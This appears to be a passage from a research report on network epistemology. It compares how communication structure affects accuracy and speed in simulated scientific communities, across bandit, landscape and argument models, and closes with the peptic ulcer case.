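Zollman's claim that the networks rank in the same order at every setting could still be true. Rosenstock and colleagues often found no difference between the cycle and the complete network, but they never found the complete network doing better, and they accept that the cycle may always have an advantage too small for their simulations to detect.

When the problem is easy, most of the remaining failures occur because all ten agents start below 0.5, which happens about once in 1,000 runs in either network. With 10,000 runs of each network, the failure rates would have to differ by roughly 0.1 of a percentage point to be distinguishable from chance, so a smaller advantage could exist at every setting and go undetected. The derivation also gives a reason not to expect a reversal when evidence arrives in small steps, but it gives no such reason for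 large steps.

Because the cycle is slower at every setting, the size of the advantage matters more than its direction to a community choosing how to communicate. Zollman writes in his 2025 survey that the value of diverse behaviour "depends critically on the difficulty of the problem", citing Rosenstock and colleagues. He counts a bandit problem as difficult when the payoffs are close together or vary widely from one trial to the next.

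How rare such problems are in the model depends on how one measures the range of settings. Rosenstock and colleagues describe the settings with a notable benefit as "a relatively small niche of the total space". They tested payoff gaps up to 0.2, and with ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the effect disappears at a gap of 0.025. The gaps that produce the effect therefore cover about an eighth of the range on an ordinary axis, but about 60 percent on a logarithmic axis, which gives equal room to each doubling of the gap.

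## What changes when researchers explore, hold firm or demand more evidence

The simulations in the previous section varied the problem but kept the agents the same. Every agent tried whichever option she thought better, dropped it as soon as her credence crossed 0.5, and updated on every result she saw. Other versions of the bandit model change this behavior, and some of the changes stop a fully connected community from getting stuck, which leaves less reason to limit communication.

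### Testing an option one doubts

Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, studied eight agents who sometimes try the option they think is worse. In most rounds, an agent takes the option with the higher average payoff so far, counting her own results and her neighbours'. With a fixed probability, the exploration rate, she takes the other one. (The literature writes this rate as ε, but this report uses ε for the payoff gap.) The worse option always pays 0. The better one pays a random amount with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, so its payoff is often negative.

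An agent who has come to believe the better option is worse still tries it occasionally, so the community never permanently stops getting evidence about it. Mistaken beliefs can delay the community but can't trap it. Kummerfeld and Zollman therefore compared networks by average payoff over all agents and rounds. The average was higher in the cycle than in the complete network when agents rarely explored, and lower when they explored a lot.

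The reason is probably that the networks recover from bad luck at different speeds. In a complete network, all eight agents have the same data, so they favour the same option. If a misleading run pushes the better option's average below 0, all eight stop using it at once, and new evidence about it comes only from exploration. At an exploration rate of 0.05, the eight agents together produce 0.4 batches of such evidence per round, so recovery may take many rounds. In a cycle, some agents are likely to have missed the bad run and still be using the better option. At a rate of 0.35, the eight agents produce 2.8 batches per round even when all of them are wrong. An agent in the complete network sees all of these, while an agent in the cycle sees about one.

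Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model at those two exploration rates. They set the better option's mean payoff to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and tried standard deviations of 9 and 3. In each simulation, every agent played 50 times per round for 1,000 rounds. The cycle did better at the low rate and the complete network did better at the high rate, but both leads shrank as the mean rose and were smaller at the lower standard deviation. The researchers ran only 100 simulations per setting, compared with at least 10,000 in their main study, so the direction of these changes is more certain than their size.

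The pattern arises because, as in the earlier model, the network matters when a single batch of results can easily mislead. When the better option has a mean payoff of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, its average over a batch of 50 plays falls below 0 about 22 percent of the time, making it look worse than the option with a payoff of 0. The chance drops to 6 percent at a mean of 2, 0.9 percent at a mean of 3 and less than 0.1 percent at a mean of 4. Cutting the standard deviation to 3 lowers it to 0.9 percent even at a mean of 1.

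The complete network wins at the high exploration rate of 0.35, but exploring that much limits the payoff agents can expect. Even after correctly identifying the better option, which has a mean payoff of 1, they spend 35 percent of their rounds on the one that yields nothing, so they can expect at most 0.65 per play. At a rate of 0.05 they can expect up to 0.95. The comparison shows which network suits a given rate of exploration but doesn't establish the best rate.

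Even a little exploration would remove the trap in Zollman's original model, though the correction would be slow. Suppose ten fully connected agents at the original settings (ε = 0.001 and 1,000 trials per round) have all given up on B, but each still tests it in one round out of 20. Together they produce an average of half a batch per round, which raises everyone's log-odds by about 0.004 if B is better. At that rate, the log-odds take about 250 rounds to rise by 1, compared with about 12 if all ten agents were testing B every round.

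### Why researchers explore too little on their own

An agent who tests an option she doubts expects a lower payoff that round. She alone takes that loss, but everyone who sees her results benefits. Suppose one exploratory batch is worth v to each person who sees it, including the explorer, and lowers the explorer's expected payoff by k. She gains from exploring only if v is greater than k. A complete network of eight gains as a group if 8v is greater than k. When k lies between v and 8v, the group would be better off if somebody explored, but no individual gains by doing so.

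In a cycle, three agents see each batch, so the range runs only from v to 3v. Wider sharing makes exploration more valuable to the community, but it also gives each member more reason to wait for others' results.

Kummerfeld and Zollman use the term "scientific state of nature" for a community whose members choose their own work without institutional control. They use simulations to challenge the common presumption that scientists do best when left alone. They conclude that encouraging unpopular and risky science would improve the results in some situations. Unlike sparse communication, this remedy changes what researchers work on and lets them keep sharing everything.

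### Strong starting beliefs

Researchers can also keep a doubtful option under study by being hard to persuade. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) found that a community can maintain a division of labour either by limiting information or by starting with extreme beliefs. The paper contains the 2010 version of the model but appeared online in 2009.

In that version, α and β describe an agent's belief about an option, and their sum works like the number of trials she has seen. An agent with α = 3 and β = 2 expects a success rate of 0.6. If a batch of 1,000 trials contains 480 successes, her expectation drops to 0.48. An agent with α = 3,000 and β = 2,000 also starts at 0.6, but the same batch lowers her expectation only to 0.58. The second agent keeps testing through a run of bad luck that would have made the first agent give up on the option, even if she sees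 everybody's results.

The same firmness makes mistaken beliefs harder to correct. An agent with α = 2,000 and β = 3,000 for the better option expects it to succeed 40 percent of the time, when it actually succeeds 50 percent of the time. If she correctly expects 49.9 percent from the other option, her colleagues would have to show her about 495,000 trials of the better option, with average results, before she preferred it. Nine colleagues in a complete network could supply these in 55 rounds, but two neighbours in a cycle would need about 250, even if both tested the better option throughout. So when beliefs were strong enough, the complete network did better than the cycle, reversing Zollman's ranking.

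How permanent this failure is depends on when the simulation stops, and Zollman stopped his after 10,000 rounds. In *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja answer that the reversal comes only from this cutoff, and that agents in every network end up with the correct theory if the simulation runs long enough. The arithmetic supports this, because a finite α and β cannot outweigh an unlimited supply of evidence. A rare exception should remain when every agent starts out expecting less from the better option than the other one delivers. Excessive firmness in this model therefore mostly causes delay, though a long enough delay is a failure for a community that needs an answer by a certain date.

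### Discounting unwelcome results

Agents with strong starting beliefs resist all evidence equally. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2022) models agents who resist evidence selectively. When a neighbour shares a batch of results, the agent calculates the probability λ of that exact batch, given her existing beliefs. She accepts the batch with probability λᵗ, where t measures her intolerance, and otherwise ignores it. If λ is 0.05, she accepts 22 percent of such batches at t = 0.5 and 5 percent at t = 1. She always accepts her own results, and at t = 0 she accepts everyone else's too, as in the original model.

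In every kind of network Gabriel and O'Connor tried, communities with a stronger bias (higher t) reached the correct consensus more often when the payoff gap was 0.001 with 1,000 trials per round. Dogmatic agents kept testing options that others had abandoned, and sometimes those options proved better. The bias always slowed agreement, sometimes dramatically, and it helped little on easy problems, which most communities already got right without it.

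But the first version of this rule filters out far more than unwelcome evidence. A batch of 1,000 trials has 1,001 possible success counts, so even the most likely count is improbable. For an option that succeeds about half the time, λ cannot be much above 0.025, so at t = 0.5 an agent rejects at least 84 percent of batches, even when they match her expectations perfectly. Much of the benefit may come from this general loss of communication, which would make the result another instance of the Zollman effect.

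Gabriel and O'Connor's second version avoids part of this problem. In it, an agent decides whether to accept a batch based only on which option it supports and how likely she thinks that option is to be the better one. The results were similar. But this rule also makes agents accept less evidence, so separating the effect of bias from that of reduced communication would take a comparison with agents who reject the same share of batches at random.

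A stronger bias did harm. Gabriel and O'Connor also simulated agents who discard every batch whose probability falls below a cutoff. Some communities then split into camps that favoured different options and permanently ignored each other's evidence. As the cutoff became stricter, splits became more common and correct consensus rarer. Fewer agents held true beliefs at high cutoffs, though often slightly more did at low ones.

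The helpful bias differs from the harmful one in leaving some chance of persuasion. An agent who accepts one batch of evidence in 50 will eventually hear enough to change her mind, while an agent who rejects everything beyond a fixed cutoff may never do so. Gabriel and O'Connor note the same pattern in two related models, where agents discount evidence from people with different beliefs or from a marginalised group. Lasting division appears in those models only when agents ignore some peers completely. A moderately biased community can still stay divided for a long time before it agrees, and until then the two kinds of bias are hard to tell apart.

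Researchers who hold firm also have to report their results honestly. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, Holman and Bruner added biased agents who only try to sway the rest of the community towards their own view, and better-connected networks were more successful in that model.

### Requiring more evidence before giving up

In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) changed several of Zollman's assumptions to make the agents and their problem more realistic. In their variants, a theory's success can change during inquiry and scientists can criticise one another's work. Scientists may also be slow to leave a theory they are working on, or treat two theories as equally promising when the difference between them is below a threshold.

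Different combinations of these changes produced very different results, and Frey and Šešelja conclude that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context. In their paper on idealized models, they add that the Zollman effect fails to appear even in some typical cases of difficult inquiry. The parameter results had already limited the benefit of sparse communication to difficult problems. Even on those problems, the benefit seems to depend on how researchers react to evidence.

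The limit on failure from the earlier sections shows how much reluctance to give up could matter. Under the ordinary rule, an agent whose credence in B starts at 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, has at most a one-third chance of giving up on B if it is better. If she waits until her credence falls below 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, misleading evidence has to shift her odds by a factor of 12 instead of 3, so the chance is at most one twelfth. In general, waiting until credence falls to d multiplies the limit by d/(1 − d).

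The following figures apply this to ten agents with random starting credences at the original settings. They are new calculations, not published simulations. As before, isolated agents stand in for the cycle, and a batch is one agent's 1,000 trials in one round.

| Credence at which agents drop B | Complete network fails | All isolated agents fail | Gap in percentage points | Batches the complete network spends on B if B is worse |
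|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ordinary rule) | 11.09% | 2.56% | 8.5 | about 350 |
| 0.3 | 4.81% | 0.45% | 4.4 | about 460 |
| 0.2 | 2.85% | 0.25% | 2.6 | about 530 |
| 0.1 | 1.32% | 0.15% | 1.2 | about 630 |

If agents keep testing B until their credence in it falls to 0.2, a complete network of ten fails in just under 3 percent of runs, about as often as Zollman's simulated cycle under the ordinary rule. The complete network still shares every result, and it is much faster. Once all ten agents are testing B, the least optimistic of them typically needs about 145 rounds to become almost certain that B is better. In a cycle, where she sees at most three batches of results per round, she would need about 480.

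When B really is worse, holding on to it means extra work. At a threshold of 0.2, the complete network runs about 530 batches on B before everyone leaves it, compared with about 350 under the ordinary rule. Ten isolated agents following the ordinary rule would run about 870, because each has to learn from her own results that B is worse. So a fully connected community whose members are slow to quit can match the reliability of isolation with less wasted work.

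In a complete network, only the member who starts out most optimistic about B has to be slow to quit. The chance of failure doesn't depend on when the others stop, though evidence accumulates faster if they continue.

A community could also require a minimum amount of data before anyone reconsiders. If the ten agents kept each choice for 100 rounds, each decision would be based on 100,000 trials per agent instead of 1,000. The information per decision would rise from 0.008 to 0.8, where the cycle's simulated advantage is less than 2 percentage points. However, agents who started with B would have to keep using it for the first 100 rounds even if it was clearly failing. Letting agents stop when their credence is low is more flexible, because they can still stop early if the evidence is strong.

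### Whether sharing less is the best remedy

Rosenstock and colleagues found it odd to restrict the flow of data when good data are hardest to get. They suggested that a community could better avoid a premature choice through stubborn or exploratory agents, or through standards for how much data it takes to confirm or reject a theory. They did not simulate such standards, but the calculations above support the suggestion for small communities at Zollman's settings. The gap in the table narrows without closing, so sparse links would still help, by about one percentage point at a threshold of 0.1.

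Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared a broader range of remedies. They studied five influences on whether a community settles too early: the density of the network, the size of the community, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive methods of learning, and weak ties (loose or occasional contacts). Reducing connectivity was only one of several ways to improve accuracy. They also found that gains in accuracy often use up a lot of resources, and argued that anyone applying these models should take those resources into account. Zollman's comparison of accuracy and speed leaves some of them out, because two communities can take equally many rounds while one does far more work on the worse option.

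Each of these remedies has a drawback for the researcher who carries it out. A researcher who continues with B at a credence of 0.2 is pursuing work she thinks will probably fail, for the benefit of colleagues who have moved on. She has the same reason to stop as the reluctant explorer in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, so outside support is important. Gabriel and O'Connor cite a review in which Wu and O'Connor argue that science has better ways to preserve diversity than encouraging people to be stubborn. For example, a central funding body can spread work across several topics while all researchers still learn from all the data.

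In the bandit model, such a body would not have to support many people. One laboratory with a guaranteed budget for B would keep producing evidence about it after the other nine had stopped. If B was better, the laboratory's results would raise everyone's log-odds by 1 in about 125 rounds, and the others would return to B as their credences passed 0.5. If B was worse, the community would put a tenth of its effort into the worse option for as long as the funding lasted.

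Less communication is therefore one of several ways to produce transient diversity. In these models, it has a large advantage only when researchers rarely test options they doubt and abandon an option as soon as the evidence turns against it. If someone can fund continued work on an unpopular option, full sharing is usually better because it is faster and uses every result. But Wu and O'Connor's conclusion applies to fields that can coordinate exploration. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that many groups outside science have no way to do this, and for them a slower exchange of evidence, or even a moderate bias, may be the only protection against settling too early.

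## Results from models of search and of argument

Many research problems involve more than a choice between two options. A chemist looking for a better catalyst may have thousands of candidates, and scientists who disagree about the cause of a disease argue over objections as well as success rates. In some models of such problems, sparse communication no longer helps. In others, it helps even in communities of 50 or 100 agents, where it has little effect in the bandit model.

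### A group stuck on a lower peak

A landscape model contains many possible solutions, each with a fixed payoff, and agents search for the one with the highest payoff. The name comes from picturing payoffs as heights. A local peak is a solution that no small change improves, even if a better one exists elsewhere. Problems with many local peaks are difficult because an agent who makes only small improvements will probably end up on a peak that isn't the highest.

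Suppose three doctors are developing a treatment with three settings: the dose (low or high), the time of day (morning or evening) and whether patients take it with food (no or yes). Writing 0 for the first choice and 1 for the second gives eight versions:

| Version | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients helped out of ten | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

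The best version is 111. But 000 is a local peak, because changing any one of its settings lowers the number helped, to 5, 4 or 3.

The doctors start at 000, 110 and 001. In each round, a doctor copies the best version among her contacts if it beats her own. Otherwise she changes one setting at random and keeps the change if it helps more patients. If all three are in contact, the doctors at 110 and 001 see that 000 helps seven patients, and both copy it. No single change improves on 000, so the group never finds 111.

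Now suppose the doctors at 000 and 110 have contact only with the doctor at 001. The doctor at 110 sees nothing better than her own version, so she experiments, and one of her three possible changes leads to 111. The doctor at 001 copies 000, so the doctor at 110 will see it in the next round. She has one try before then, with a one-in-three chance of success. If she finds 111, the other two copy it within two rounds. If the news about 000 took two rounds longer to reach her, she would have three tries and a 70 percent chance.

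The payoffs in this example are exact, so nobody gets an unlucky sample. The group gets stuck because everyone moves to the same version before anyone has explored the alternatives.

### The short run and the long run

Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated this kind of search on NK landscapes. A solution is a string of N digits, and the payoff from each digit depends on K of the others. When K is 0, agents can improve each digit separately and there is only one peak. As K rises, the number of local peaks grows. They compared a complete network with a lattice, where agents are linked only to their nearest neighbours. The complete network did better over short periods because good solutions spread quickly, but the lattice did better in the long run.

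The best network depends partly on how long the search can last. In the bandit model in *Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024), the best density for larger communities was about 35 percent of all possible links after 2,000 rounds but closer to 20 percent after 10,000.

### A narrow best peak

*Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2013) measured how the advantage of sparse networks changes as the best hypothesis gets harder to find. In the model, a hypothesis is a number between 0 and 1. The best one is at the top of a narrow spike, with a payoff of 0.95, and most of the others lie on a broad hump that peaks at 0.85. An adjustable exponent makes the spike sharper and so harder to find.

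Fifty agents start at random points. If one of an agent's contacts has a better hypothesis than hers, she moves about halfway towards the best one she can see, with a small random error. Agents find new hypotheses only by moving this way, so the group stops making discoveries once everyone stops moving. A run succeeds if any agent scores above 0.85, which is possible only on the spike.

Grim and colleagues ran each network 1,000 times at each level of difficulty. With the spike at 0.4 and an exponent of 2, agents in a ring (the same network as Zollman's cycle) succeeded in over 70 percent of runs, and agents in the complete network in a little over 20 percent. At an exponent of 3, the figures were 60 and 18 percent. These gaps are much larger than the 8-point gap in Zollman's bandit model, but they narrowed on the hardest landscapes, because even agents in the ring seldom found the spike.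 Agents in the ring also took longest to agree.

The complete network does little better here than random guessing. All its members head for the best starting hypothesis and halve their distance to it every round, so they soon stop exploring new parts of the landscape. The chance that at least one of 50 random starting points already scores above 0.85 is about 24 percent at an exponent of 2 and 17 percent at an exponent of 3. These figures, newly calculated from the formula for the spike, nearly match the complete network's success rates. In a ring, agents in different places head for different hypotheses, so the group tests more of the landscape before it agrees.

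The size of the advantage depends heavily on where the spike is. When Grim and colleagues moved it to the exact centre, the ring's success rate at an exponent of 2 rose above 95 percent, while the complete network's stayed a little above 25 percent. With the spike there, the hump is highest at the two ends of the landscape, and an agent who moves halfway from one end to the other lands near the spike. The gap was smaller on a landscape that wraps around and so has no centre, where the ring succeeded in about 80 percent of runs at an exponent of 1 and the complete network in 48 percent.

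Grim and colleagues also tried communities of 1,000 agents, each with about ten contacts, at an exponent of 2.5. These communities succeeded in more than 90 percent of runs under every arrangement of links. By the calculation above, at least one of 1,000 agents starts high enough on the spike about 99 percent of the time, so the choice of network can make little difference. The confident optimist protects large communities in the bandit model in a similar way.

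### Whom to copy

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, tried to explain why Lazer and Friedman's simulations favoured sparse networks when a laboratory experiment had favoured dense ones. They simulated 100 agents on two NK landscapes, one with a single peak (K = 0) and one with many (K = 7). Each solution was a string of 15 binary digits, which gave 32,768 possible solutions. They compared ten networks over 200 rounds and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

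In the main comparison, each agent looks at three of her contacts in every round. She considers the solution with the highest payoff among the three under the "best member" rule, or the most common one under the "conformity" rule. She adopts it only if it beats her own, and otherwise she tries changing one digit.

On the landscape with many peaks, sparse networks did better under the best-member rule and dense networks did better under conformity. The best-member rule spreads a good solution so fast that a dense network soon settles on it and stops finding better ones. Under conformity, a new solution is rarely the most common among three contacts, so agents experiment longer and a good solution needs many links to spread. On the landscape with one peak, agents eventually found the best solution whichever rule they used.

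Conformity outperformed the best-member rule in every network, so the highest payoffs came from dense networks whose members were slow to copy. Being slow to give up an option had a similar benefit in the bandit model.

But even in the complete network, an agent looked at only three of its 99 contacts in each round. When Barkoczi and Galesic let agents look at nine, both rules produced lower payoffs on the landscape with many peaks. Taking in less information each round therefore helped, even where having more contacts also helped.

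*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) lets agents collaborate as well as copy solutions. Collaborating agents combine their perspectives to find solutions that neither would have reached alone. Sparse networks did better when agents mostly copied, and dense networks did better when they mostly collaborated. Groups in dense networks could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

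### Theories as sets of arguments

An argument model represents a theory as a set of claims and the objections to them. Suppose a study finds bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients, and supporters of a rival theory object that contamination could explain the finding. In the model, this objection attacks the study, and a second study that rules out contamination defends it. If critics then find a flaw in the second study, the first loses that defence.

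In *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019) simulated agents who explore three theories of this kind, each containing 85 arguments. The agents gradually discover the arguments and the attacks on them. In the best theory, every attack has an answer, but the theory can look weak until agents find those answers. Agents work in groups of five that pool their knowledge, and a representative of each group passes its recent findings to linked groups.

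Borg and colleagues connected the groups in a cycle, a wheel or a complete network and ran 10,000 simulations at each setting. The complete network found the best theory more often than the others, and it did so sooner. This held on easy and difficult problems alike, where "difficult" means that the weaker theories are almost as well defended as the best one. (The paper lists about 35 percent of the weaker theories' arguments as undefended in the easy case and 85 percent in the difficult case, which appears to be the wrong way round.)

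The sparse networks did worse because representatives pass on only recent findings. A group that misses a finding when it first circulates may never hear of it, and so may lack the one study that answers a serious objection to a theory. Missing a batch of trials in the bandit model does much less damage, because later batches provide the same kind of evidence. The size of this disadvantage probably depends on the assumption that old findings disappear, so limited contact should do less harm in fields where researchers can look up earlier papers.

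Borg and colleagues also varied how agents judge theories. Suppose an agent knows three arguments of one theory, of which one is defended and two are not. She knows six arguments of another, of which three are defended and three are not. Four ways of judging split evenly between them:

- Counting defended arguments favours the larger theory, by three to one.
- Counting undefended arguments favours the smaller theory, which has two to the other's three.
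- Dividing the undefended arguments by all known arguments favours the larger theory, because only half of its arguments are undefended, compared with two thirds.
- Multiplying the undefended arguments by all known arguments favours the smaller theory, with a score of 6 to 18. This rule tolerates fewer problems as a theory grows.

Agents who counted defended arguments found the best theory least often, whatever their network. Agents who followed the other rules switched theories more often and so learned more about each one.

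Whether caution helped also depended on the rule. Borg and colleagues made some agents stay with their theory until a rival had looked clearly better in ten rounds. This caution made the complete network more successful when agents counted defended arguments. In every other combination of rule and network, it made no difference or did harm. However, the model has no penalty for switching theories. In a field where switching requires new training or equipment, caution would also spare researchers from repeatedly retraining or re-equipping.

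Longer disagreement did not reliably produce more success. On the difficult problem, agents who judged theories by the number of defended arguments did best when they disagreed almost none of the time or 70 to 80 percent of the time. When agents used the share of undefended arguments instead, success declined as disagreement lasted longer. The value of transient diversity therefore depends on how scientists judge theories, even when the problem and the network stay the same.

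### Repeating an opinion

Agents in a bandit model share data and count each result once. In practice, researchers often share only a conclusion, and the same conclusion can reach a colleague several times. Angere and Olsson (2017), in *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, simulated communities of 25 agents who are trying to work out whether a claim is true. Each agent sometimes gets a result from her own inquiry. These results are right 55 percent of the time on average in one version of the model and 75 percent in the other. She can also tell her contacts whether she thinks the claim is true, if her credence is far enough from 0.5.

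More links made these communities less accurate at both levels of accuracy. In Angere and Olsson's simulations, average credence in the true claim rose about five times as much after 25 rounds with no communication as with every possible link. Requiring agents to be more certain before they spoke made no difference.

Repetition explains much of the harm. An agent who thinks a colleague is right two times in three doubles her odds when she hears the colleague's opinion. If the colleague states the same opinion five times without learning anything new, and her trust in the colleague stays the same, she multiplies her odds by 32 because of a single opinion. Agents also adjust how much they trust each source, including their own inquiry. When colleagues convince an agent of something false, she may conclude that her own correct results are unreliable, which leaves her no way to discover the mistake.

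Angere and Olsson then allowed an agent to repeat a claim to the same person only if her own inquiry had produced new support for it since the last time. When agents also had to be nearly certain of a claim before making it, additional links never lowered the average credence in the truth under this restriction. A looser version also counted new support heard from other people, and communities then did best with about half of all possible links. But the restrictions did not help much with decisions by majority vote. The majority was most often right when agents communicated rarely or not at all, and a high certainty requirement made only a small amount of communication worthwhile.

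Sharing evidence instead of opinions removes the double counting, but agents can still pass evidence on selectively. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) gave each of 100 agents one piece of evidence and varied how many pieces they could exchange at a meeting. Agents chose what to share partly based on what they already believed. Larger exchanges led the whole group to the truth when agents met at random, but when agents mostly met others who agreed with them, larger exchanges split the group into opposing camps and produced the least accurate beliefs. These results concern the amount shared per meeting, not network density, which the study did not vary.

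### Sharing predictions or preferences

A scientist can tell a colleague what a theory predicts without saying whether she believes it. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, modelled predictions and beliefs as separate kinds of message. Their agents compare two historical accounts of combustion. In one, a burning substance releases phlogiston and should lose mass, while in the other it takes up oxygen and should gain mass.

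In the main experiment, 24 agents in a complete network first observed a loss of mass, and then the evidence changed to a gain. Four agents saw the change clearly, while the other 20 received only weak evidence of it. When agents shared how strongly they favoured each theory, the 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When agents kept these preferences private, the 20 had not reached that point by the end of the simulation. When agents shared only their predictions, the 20 predicted slightly better but moved towards the oxygen theory even more slowly than with no communication.

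Sharing verdicts helps in Hallgren and colleagues' model but does harm in Angere and Olsson's because the agents use the verdicts differently. Angere and Olsson's agents add every verdict to their evidence as if it were new. In Hallgren and colleagues' model, each agent moves 2 percent of the way towards the group's average preference in each round, so a repeated opinion doesn't accumulate in the same way.

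Hallgren and colleagues did not vary network density in their main experiments, but in an additional experiment with both kinds of sharing they compared a ring, a wheel, a pair of loosely connected communities and a complete network. The new theory spread fastest in the complete network and the wheel, whose hub was one of the four well-informed agents. In the ring it was still spreading after 600 rounds. These results concern how fast a theory spreads, not discovery. Both theories remain available throughout and agents do not choose their experiments, so no community can lose the evidence for a theory by abandoning it.

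### What "difficult" means in each model

"Difficult" means something different in almost every one of these models, so a result about difficult problems in one may not carry over to another.

| Work | What makes the problem difficult | Which network does better |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenstock and colleagues | Nearly equal payoffs and little data per round | Sparse on difficult problems, with no detectable difference on easy ones |
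| Lazer and Friedman | Many local peaks | Dense in the short run, sparse in the long run |
| Grim and colleagues | A very narrow best peak | Sparse, but by less on the hardest problems |
| Barkoczi and Galesic | Many local peaks | Sparse if agents copy the best solution, dense if they copy the most common |
| Borg and colleagues | Weaker theories almost as well defended as the best | Dense on easy and difficult problems |
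| Angere and Olsson | Inquiry only slightly better than chance | Sparse, unless agents share only new and near-certain claims and the aim is accurate average belief |
| Hallgren and colleagues | Weak evidence for most agents | Dense is faster, with no test of discovery |

In the bandit and landscape models, sparse links help because early agreement stops a community from finding anything better. The agents in Angere and Olsson's model keep inquiring whatever they believe, so sparse links help mainly by preventing them from counting old opinions as new evidence. A rule against repetition can partly prevent this without removing any links. In Borg and colleagues' model, missing a finding does more damage than agreeing early, and dense links are better even on difficult problems.

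The size at which a community stops benefiting from sparse communication also differs between models. In Barkoczi and Galesic's model, sparse networks still beat dense ones with 100 agents when the agents copied the best solution. On a landscape, a community is large enough to share freely when some member is likely to start near the best solution. The more solutions there are to search, the more members this takes.

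## Whether a result confined to hard problems applies to real science

Zollman and his critics now agree that sparse communication helps mainly on difficult problems. The implications for real scientists are less clear, because nobody knows how difficult their problems are on the model's scale.

### The case for lower confidence

Rosenstock and colleagues distinguish two uses of a model. One is to show "how possibly" something could happen. For example, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that words cannot acquire meaning unless people already share linguistic conventions, and Brian Skyrms answered him with models in which meaning emerges from simple learning and evolution. One working example is enough to answer Quine, even if it works only under very special settings.

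Rosenstock and colleagues call Zollman's model a "how-potentially" model, meaning that it identifies something that might happen in real communities and gives people a reason to look for it. They think the search is most worthwhile if the effect survives changes to the model, or if we are fairly confident that real communities meet the conditions that produce it. The Zollman effect does poorly on both tests, because it disappears with a moderately larger payoff gap, more data or more agents, and because the model leaves out so much that nobody can say which settings describe a real community. They conclude that we should worry somewhat less about the effect in real science. They avoid a stronger claim, partly because another model and two laboratory experiments had found something similar.

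The abstract of the January 2016 preprint made two blunter statements that the published abstract omits. It said that only robust results should be used to give real-world advice, and it called reduced connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". That description is hard to defend on accuracy alone, because the complete network was never more accurate than the cycle in the main simulations, but easier if speed counts too, since the cycle was always slower.

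Philosophers also disagree about whether robustness is evidence at all. Rosenstock and colleagues agree with those who think a result gains support when it survives changes to a model. Others, including Nancy Cartwright, deny this. One reason for caution is that a result can survive every change the modellers try and still depend on an assumption they never changed.

### A share of settings is not a probability

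Rosenstock and colleagues write that "for the majority of the parameter space there is no effect", but the size of that majority depends on the range of payoff gaps they chose to test. With ten agents, the effect covers about an eighth of that range. If they had extended the range to 0.5, the largest gap possible, the effect would have covered only a twentieth. To know how much the effect matters, we need to know how often scientists face gaps small enough to produce it.

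Nobody seems to have published this reply, and it only partly answers the argument. Someone who believed Zollman's original claim that the ranking holds at every setting should expect less from sparse links after seeing the later simulations. How much less depends on how common hard problems are. Suppose a field is made up of communities of ten, and a tenth of its problems are as hard as Zollman's and the rest are easy. Sparse links would then raise the field's average success rate by about 0.8 percentage points but slow down work on every problem. If three quarters of the problems were hard, the gain would be about 6 points. The field could limit sharing only on the hard problems, but it would have to recognise them in advance.

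### Open questions are harder than average

Scientists settle easy questions quickly, so the questions still open at any time are disproportionately hard. A fully connected community of ten needs roughly 145 rounds to become sure of the better option when the gap between the options is 0.001, but only about three rounds when the gap is 0.01. Suppose new questions arrive at a steady rate and one in 50 has the smaller gap. Of every 50 questions, the hard one stays open for about 145 rounds and the 49 easy ones for a combined total of about 147, so about half of the questions open at any time are hard.

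This argument also appears to be new, and it supports Zollman. Researchers decide how to communicate about questions that are still open, so the share of hard problems among all questions is the wrong guide.

However, a question can stay open for reasons unrelated to its payoff gap, for example because nobody has worked on it or built the instrument it requires. Selection also takes time. In a field only a few rounds old, most easy questions are still open, so the open questions are hardly more difficult than the full set.

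Some open questions may also be too hard for the choice of network to matter. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) reports simulations of groups looking for the shortest route through a set of cities, a problem that gets harder as cities are added. The choice between a chain of agents and a complete network mattered most in these simulations at intermediate difficulty. On very hard problems, other people's promising ideas may give no useful direction.

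In the bandit model, the accuracy advantage does not shrink in this way if the community has unlimited time, but it does under a deadline. At a gap of 0.0001, the complete network of ten would need roughly 14,500 rounds. With a deadline of 1,000 rounds, it would usually still be undecided, and a cycle would be even further from agreement.

Mistakes also matter less when the payoff gap is small. At a gap of 0.001, a community that settles on the worse drug helps one fewer patient in every 1,000, so the cycle's advantage of 8 percentage points helps about eight more patients in every 100,000. In real research, though, the early results of two theories can look almost equally good even when one will eventually prove far more valuable. The history of peptic ulcers seems to be an example.

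### The peptic ulcer case

From the nineteenth century on, the two leading explanations for peptic ulcers were excess stomach acid and bacteria. Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* reports that many historians describe a long first phase in which researchers investigated both and neither explanation gained a decisive advantage. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, published a study of 1,180 people that found no bacteria in the lining of the stomach. His method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria involved in ulcers. For about three decades, researchers concentrated on acid. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that turned out to be the main cause of ulcers.

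Zollman thought Palmer's study had been too influential. He suggested that scientists might have accepted the bacterial theory sooner if fewer people had read the study or found it convincing.

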